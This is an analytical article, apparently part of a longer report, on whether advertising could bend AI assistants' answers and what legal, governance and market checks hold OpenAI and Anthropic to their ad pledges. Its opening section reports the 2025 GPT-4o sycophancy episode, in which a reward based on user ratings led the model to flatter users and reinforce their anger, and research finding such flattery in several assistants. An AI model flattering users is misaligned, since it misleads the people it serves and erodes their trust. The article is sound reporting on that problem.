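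### Do ad incentives change how a model is trained?

There is no direct evidence that ads have changed an assistant's answers or its users' trust. But one of OpenAI's models went wrong because of what the company rewarded in training, before ChatGPT had ads.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

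OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model receives a score for each answer and gradually learns to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

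OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases checked for flattery.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found flattery in five leading assistants, including Anthropic's Claude, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. A company that doesn't sell ads still has a reason to please its customers.

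The episode shows that a company can accidentally distort its model while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless, and that its own tests can miss the problem. It doesn't show that ads would have the same effect. They could do so only if ad revenue influenced which answers or model versions the company prefers.

Ads could change an assistant's answers even if no advertiser were involved in the change. For example, OpenAI might have to choose between two new versions of ChatGPT that users like equally. With the first, 10% of conversations show an ad. The second tends to bring up things to buy, so 12% do. If each ad earns the same amount, the second version brings in 20% more ad revenue. A company that used revenue to break the tie would pick the second version, and after several such choices the assistant would bring up shopping much more often.

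OpenAI said in February that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. If it applies that standard to every decision about training and release, revenue can't decide between otherwise equal options. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out that users can't check whether OpenAI does this, because they can't see the training data or the methods used to adjust the model.

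Users would also find a slight increase in product suggestions much harder to spot than flattery. They noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days because the praise was ridiculous. An assistant that suggested a product in 12% of conversations instead of 10% would seem normal, and many of its suggestions would be useful.

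## What would keep either company to its word?

Mostly, the fear of losing customers would keep either company to its word. Anthropic could put ads in Claude, and OpenAI could put them in ChatGPT's answers, without asking users or a regulator for permission. US law can punish a company that breaks a promise while still making it, but it does much less about a company that openly withdraws the promise.

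| | Anthropic: no ads in Claude | OpenAI: no ads in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the promise appears | A blog post and a Super Bowl commercial | Blog posts and help pages |
| Who could change it | Executives, most of all the founders | Executives |
| Who could overrule them | A board whose majority a trust elects | A board that a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| Main cost of changing it | Public embarrassment, lost customers and the expense of building an ad business | Users' trust in every answer, including those on paid plans |
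| Who could object but not stop it | Users, employees, business customers and public shareholders | Users, employees, business customers and most investors |

### How firm is the ad-free pledge?

Anthropic left itself room to drop the pledge. After describing how it might widen access through cheaper plans and regional prices, it wrote that if it needed to "revisit this approach", it would "be transparent about our reasons". "This approach" could mean refusing ads, or only the way Anthropic funds access without them, but either reading allows ads. The company promises an explanation but not advance notice, a waiting period or a choice for existing users, so it could publish its reasons the same day the first ad appeared.

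The pledge also rules out product placements only if users "did not ask for" them. Anthropic could launch an optional feature for sponsored offers and argue that anyone who switched it on had asked for them. Critics could reply that Anthropic rejected opt-in ads in the same post, but the dispute would be about wording, and the breach would not be obvious.

OpenAI's wording is firmer than Anthropic's. In February it listed independent answers among the things that would "always remain true", and it did not reserve the right to reconsider.

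Rijo found no sign in Anthropic's S-1 that the company plans to sell ads, but the filing doesn't seem to repeat the pledge either. The filing runs to 335 pages and describes risks on 93 of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), so it had room for the pledge. Investors can sue over materially false statements in an S-1, so repeating the pledge there would have made it riskier to abandon.

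Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) wouldn't necessarily hold it to its pledge either. Its board could refuse ads at some cost to profits, or introduce them to pay for wider access, as OpenAI, also a PBC, says it is doing. The board could defend both choices as balancing profit against the company's public purpose. Users couldn't challenge the decision on these grounds, because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over the balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

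### Who could overrule Anthropic's executives?

Public shareholders couldn't hold Anthropic to its pledge as long as its founders agree among themselves. The seven cofounders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. The company warns that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

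If an investment fund proposed that Anthropic study advertising and every Class A holder voted for it, the founders could still defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%. But if the founders couldn't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F share's votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public would decide. The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

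The founders also have a smaller share of the profits than of the votes, so they have less to gain from ads than their voting power might imply. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. If so, the company has roughly 17 billion shares, and the seven founders own about 10% of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits and just over half the votes.

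The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the other check. It elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust doesn't approve products, so if Anthropic's executives wanted ads and the trustees objected, they would have to work through the directors they had chosen or replace them, which would be a drastic response to a dispute over ads. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and a fifth seat is empty.

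Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. That focus might be more useful in a dispute about advertising. These arrangements protect the founders' freedom to keep or drop the pledge, but none of them requires anyone to defend it.

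### Will public shareholders want ads in Claude?

Shareholders can put pressure on a company without winning a vote by selling their shares. This lowers the share price, which makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock. Even before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares at a discount because it is a public benefit corporation.

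The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Phillips (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that shareholders would be watching for progress towards a business that no longer needs to constantly raise cash. He reported that about half of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in spending commitments falls due before the end of 2030. Spread over about four years, that is around $110 billion a year, well above the company's current annualized revenue. He put its cash after the listing at about $200 billion, which gives it some time.

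Phillips didn't mention ads, but in the advertising trade press, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggested in November that the listing and the size of these commitments could test Anthropic's refusal to run ads, while advertisers' interest in Claude's audience was growing.

Ads would currently cover little of Anthropic's $110 billion computing bill. If Claude earned as much from ads per user as ChatGPT did before the holidays, it might bring in about $295 million a year, less than 0.3% of that amount. A shareholder worried about computing costs would do better to ask for higher prices or more business customers. The pressure to run ads would become serious if Claude gained a large free audience, or if business sales stalled and investors started looking for a new source of growth.

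### What could push OpenAI across its line?

OpenAI faces more pressure than Anthropic and has more to lose. It plans to go public in 2027, but its revenue is running about 20% below its own expectations, and its ad revenue will probably fall more than $1.5 billion short of the 2026 forecast. It needs to show new shareholders a growing ad business.

OpenAI could still grow its advertising business a great deal without breaking its promise of answer independence. It could show three labelled cards instead of one, move them above the answer, or put them under far more conversations. A company in a hurry would probably try all of that before selling places in the answers.

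Paid answers would also be a bad deal for OpenAI today. Suppose they doubled ad revenue from its pre-holiday pace, adding $2 billion a year. OpenAI earns about half of its $50 billion annualized revenue from consumers, which leaves roughly $23 billion after subtracting ads. If OpenAI lost 9% of that because people stopped trusting ChatGPT, the gain would be gone, even before counting any business customers that left.

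Hitzig argues that OpenAI's incentive to override its own rules gets stronger as its ad revenue grows. On the company's forecast for 2030, a format that raised ad revenue by only 10% would bring in an extra $10 billion. The argument applies even if everyone at OpenAI now means what the company says.

Going public would also restrain OpenAI somewhat. It would have to describe its ads in its own S-1, and if it misstated how they work, investors as well as users could bring claims. It would probably also have to report ad revenue regularly, so outsiders could see how much it had come to depend on ads.

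Inside OpenAI, the strongest check is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on questions of safety and security. That might cover quietly steering people in distress towards a paid product, but it doesn't obviously cover choosing where to put an ad.

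### What can the Federal Trade Commission enforce?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

A published promise about ads fits this test well. Suppose a mattress company secretly paid Anthropic to have Claude recommend its products while the pledge stayed on Anthropic's website. The pledge would be false, users would reasonably believe it, and some would have chosen Claude because of it. The same would apply if OpenAI sold a place in ChatGPT's answers while still promising that ads don't influence them.

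Now suppose that Anthropic announces in March that Claude's free version will carry labelled ads from May, and rewrites the pledge. New users would know what they were getting, so a claim of deception would be weak unless the FTC could show that Anthropic never intended to keep its word. Two groups would have a better complaint:

- Customers who had paid in advance. Someone who spent $204 on a year of Claude Pro partly because it had no ads could object if ads reached that plan before the year was over.
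- People whose old conversations Anthropic used to choose the ads. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, the FTC objected when the company applied a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

The law already requires some of what the two companies promise. The FTC has long treated an ad that looks like independent advice as deceptive, so a secret embedded ad would be risky even for a company that had promised nothing. A disclosed ad would usually be legal. If ChatGPT recommended a hot sauce and disclosed that the maker had paid, it would go against OpenAI's current principle, but it might not break any law if OpenAI had withdrawn that principle first.

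Enforcement is slow, and a first offence often costs little. The FTC usually settles such cases by ordering the company to stop and putting it under supervision, and large penalties come only if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled an FTC complaint about its privacy changes in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that settlement.

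The FTC would also have to discover the breach. Outside researchers can study which people see ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does this for the Free and Go tiers. Outsiders can't see whether ad revenue affected a decision about training. The FTC can demand the internal documents that would show this, but it needs a reason to ask, which would most likely come from a whistleblower.

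### Have regulators or legislators acted on ads in chatbots?

The FTC is investigating both companies, but apparently not over ads. On 14 October 2026 it sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. According to Axios, the FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The last two categories could easily include the ad-free pledge, the Super Bowl campaign and OpenAI's five principles. Nothing in the Axios report suggests that the FTC has asked whether the companies keep their promises on ads.

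On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. State lawsuits are therefore a second way to enforce a published promise, though this one isn't about ads either.

The most direct action in Congress has been a set of letters. On 22 January, six days after OpenAI announced its ad test, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven technology companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement*, 2026). Markey (2026) asked both OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had made, or intended to make, commercial deals that would influence how their chatbots are trained or what they recommend. He also asked OpenAI whether a conversation about a crisis, though it shows no ads, could affect the ads a user sees later.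 OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive topics, as announced in January, didn't rule that out.

Markey gave the companies until 12 February to answer. Anthropic published its pledge eight days before the deadline, and the pledge answers his first question, whether Anthropic intended to put ads or paid recommendations in Claude. The letter may have influenced the timing, though OpenAI's announcement and the approaching Super Bowl are enough to explain it. Neither company's reply seems to be public, and a senator acting alone can't compel them to reply.

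Markey also pointed out that the FTC had warned about companies disguising a sales pitch as a friend's recommendation, in material it has since taken down. Removing the material doesn't change the law, but it suggests that the subject has become less of a priority.

Utah has gone furthest. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) took effect in May 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads. It requires a mental health chatbot to label every ad clearly and disclose any sponsorship or business connection behind it. It also bars the supplier from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present the ad. The only exception is that the supplier may use it to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself.

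This would outlaw matching ads to the conversation, which is the basic method of ChatGPT's ads. But the law covers a chatbot only if it holds conversations like those with a therapist and its supplier presents it, or a reasonable person would regard it, as able to treat or help manage a mental health condition. Plenty of people use ChatGPT that way, but a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would see it as that kind of product, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to argue that they wouldn't. Utah can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, so a thousand ads could cost $2.5 million if each counted separately.

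Other states may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and tracks which ones restrict advertising. It marks Michigan's SB 760, which has passed a chamber, for limits on optimizing for engagement but not for limits on ads. Such limits would address Anthropic's main worry about separate ads without restricting the ads themselves.

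Congress is also considering a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). OpenAI says it already doesn't sell users' data, and a ban on sales might not stop it from using that data to choose ads.

### Do limits on advertising erode?

Several precedents support part of Anthropic's claim that advertising tends to expand and blur boundaries.

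The best-known broken promise about ads is WhatsApp's. In 2012 Jan Koum, co-founder of the messaging app, wrote in a post called "Why we don't sell ads" that where there is advertising, "you the user are the product". Facebook bought the company in 2014, and Koum assured users that ads would not interrupt their messages. Both founders had left by the end of 2018. In June 2025 WhatsApp introduced ads in its Updates tab, which holds status posts and channels.

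WhatsApp kept its promise of no ads for 13 years and broke it after its founders had sold control. It did keep its narrower assurance that ads would stay out of personal chats. WhatsApp encrypts those chats so that its owner can't read them, which also makes it hard to target ads based on what people say, an obstacle OpenAI doesn't face.

Google is a closer match for OpenAI. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google began selling search ads anyway and set them apart with a coloured background. In 2013 FTC staff wrote to search companies that ads had become harder to tell from other results. Google soon replaced the shading with a small yellow label, which it later changed to green and then to black. In 2016 it also raised the maximum number of ads above the results from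 three to four for some searches.

The trend has had exceptions. In 2020 Google partly retreated from a design that made ads and ordinary results look almost the same. In 2025 it began grouping text ads under a larger "Sponsored results" heading, with a button to hide them.

Brin and Page also made a promise in Google's listing papers, writing in a 2004 letter to investors that the company didn't accept payment for its search results or for inclusion in them. In 2012 Google turned its free product search into Google Shopping, where only merchants who paid could appear. It labelled those listings as sponsored, and in 2020 it let merchants back into the Shopping tab for free. In a quarter of a century of advertising, Google has shrunk its ad labels and turned one kind of result into ads, but it has never said that it sells places in its ordinary web results.

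Netflix is a closer parallel to Anthropic. In 2019, as a listed company, it told shareholders that being ad-free was a deep part of its brand and that speculation about it selling ads was false. In early 2022 it lost subscribers for the first time in more than a decade, and by November it was selling a cheaper plan with ads, though its more expensive plans remained ad-free.

WhatsApp reversed its position on ads after a change of control, and Netflix did so when its growth stopped. The Class F share gives Anthropic some protection against a change of control for as long as enough founders stay, but nothing protects the company if its growth stops.

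These are famous cases because the companies changed their minds, so they can't show how often such promises fail. Wikipedia has kept its pages free of ads for more than two decades. In 2002 the mere suggestion that it might carry them led many of its Spanish-language volunteers to leave and start a rival encyclopedia with its articles, which Wikipedia's free licence allowed. A nonprofit funded mainly by donations has run the site since 2003, so there are no shareholders to satisfy. Contributors who object to ads can also leave with a copy of the encyclopedia, while Claude's users can cancel their subscriptions but can't take a copy of the model.
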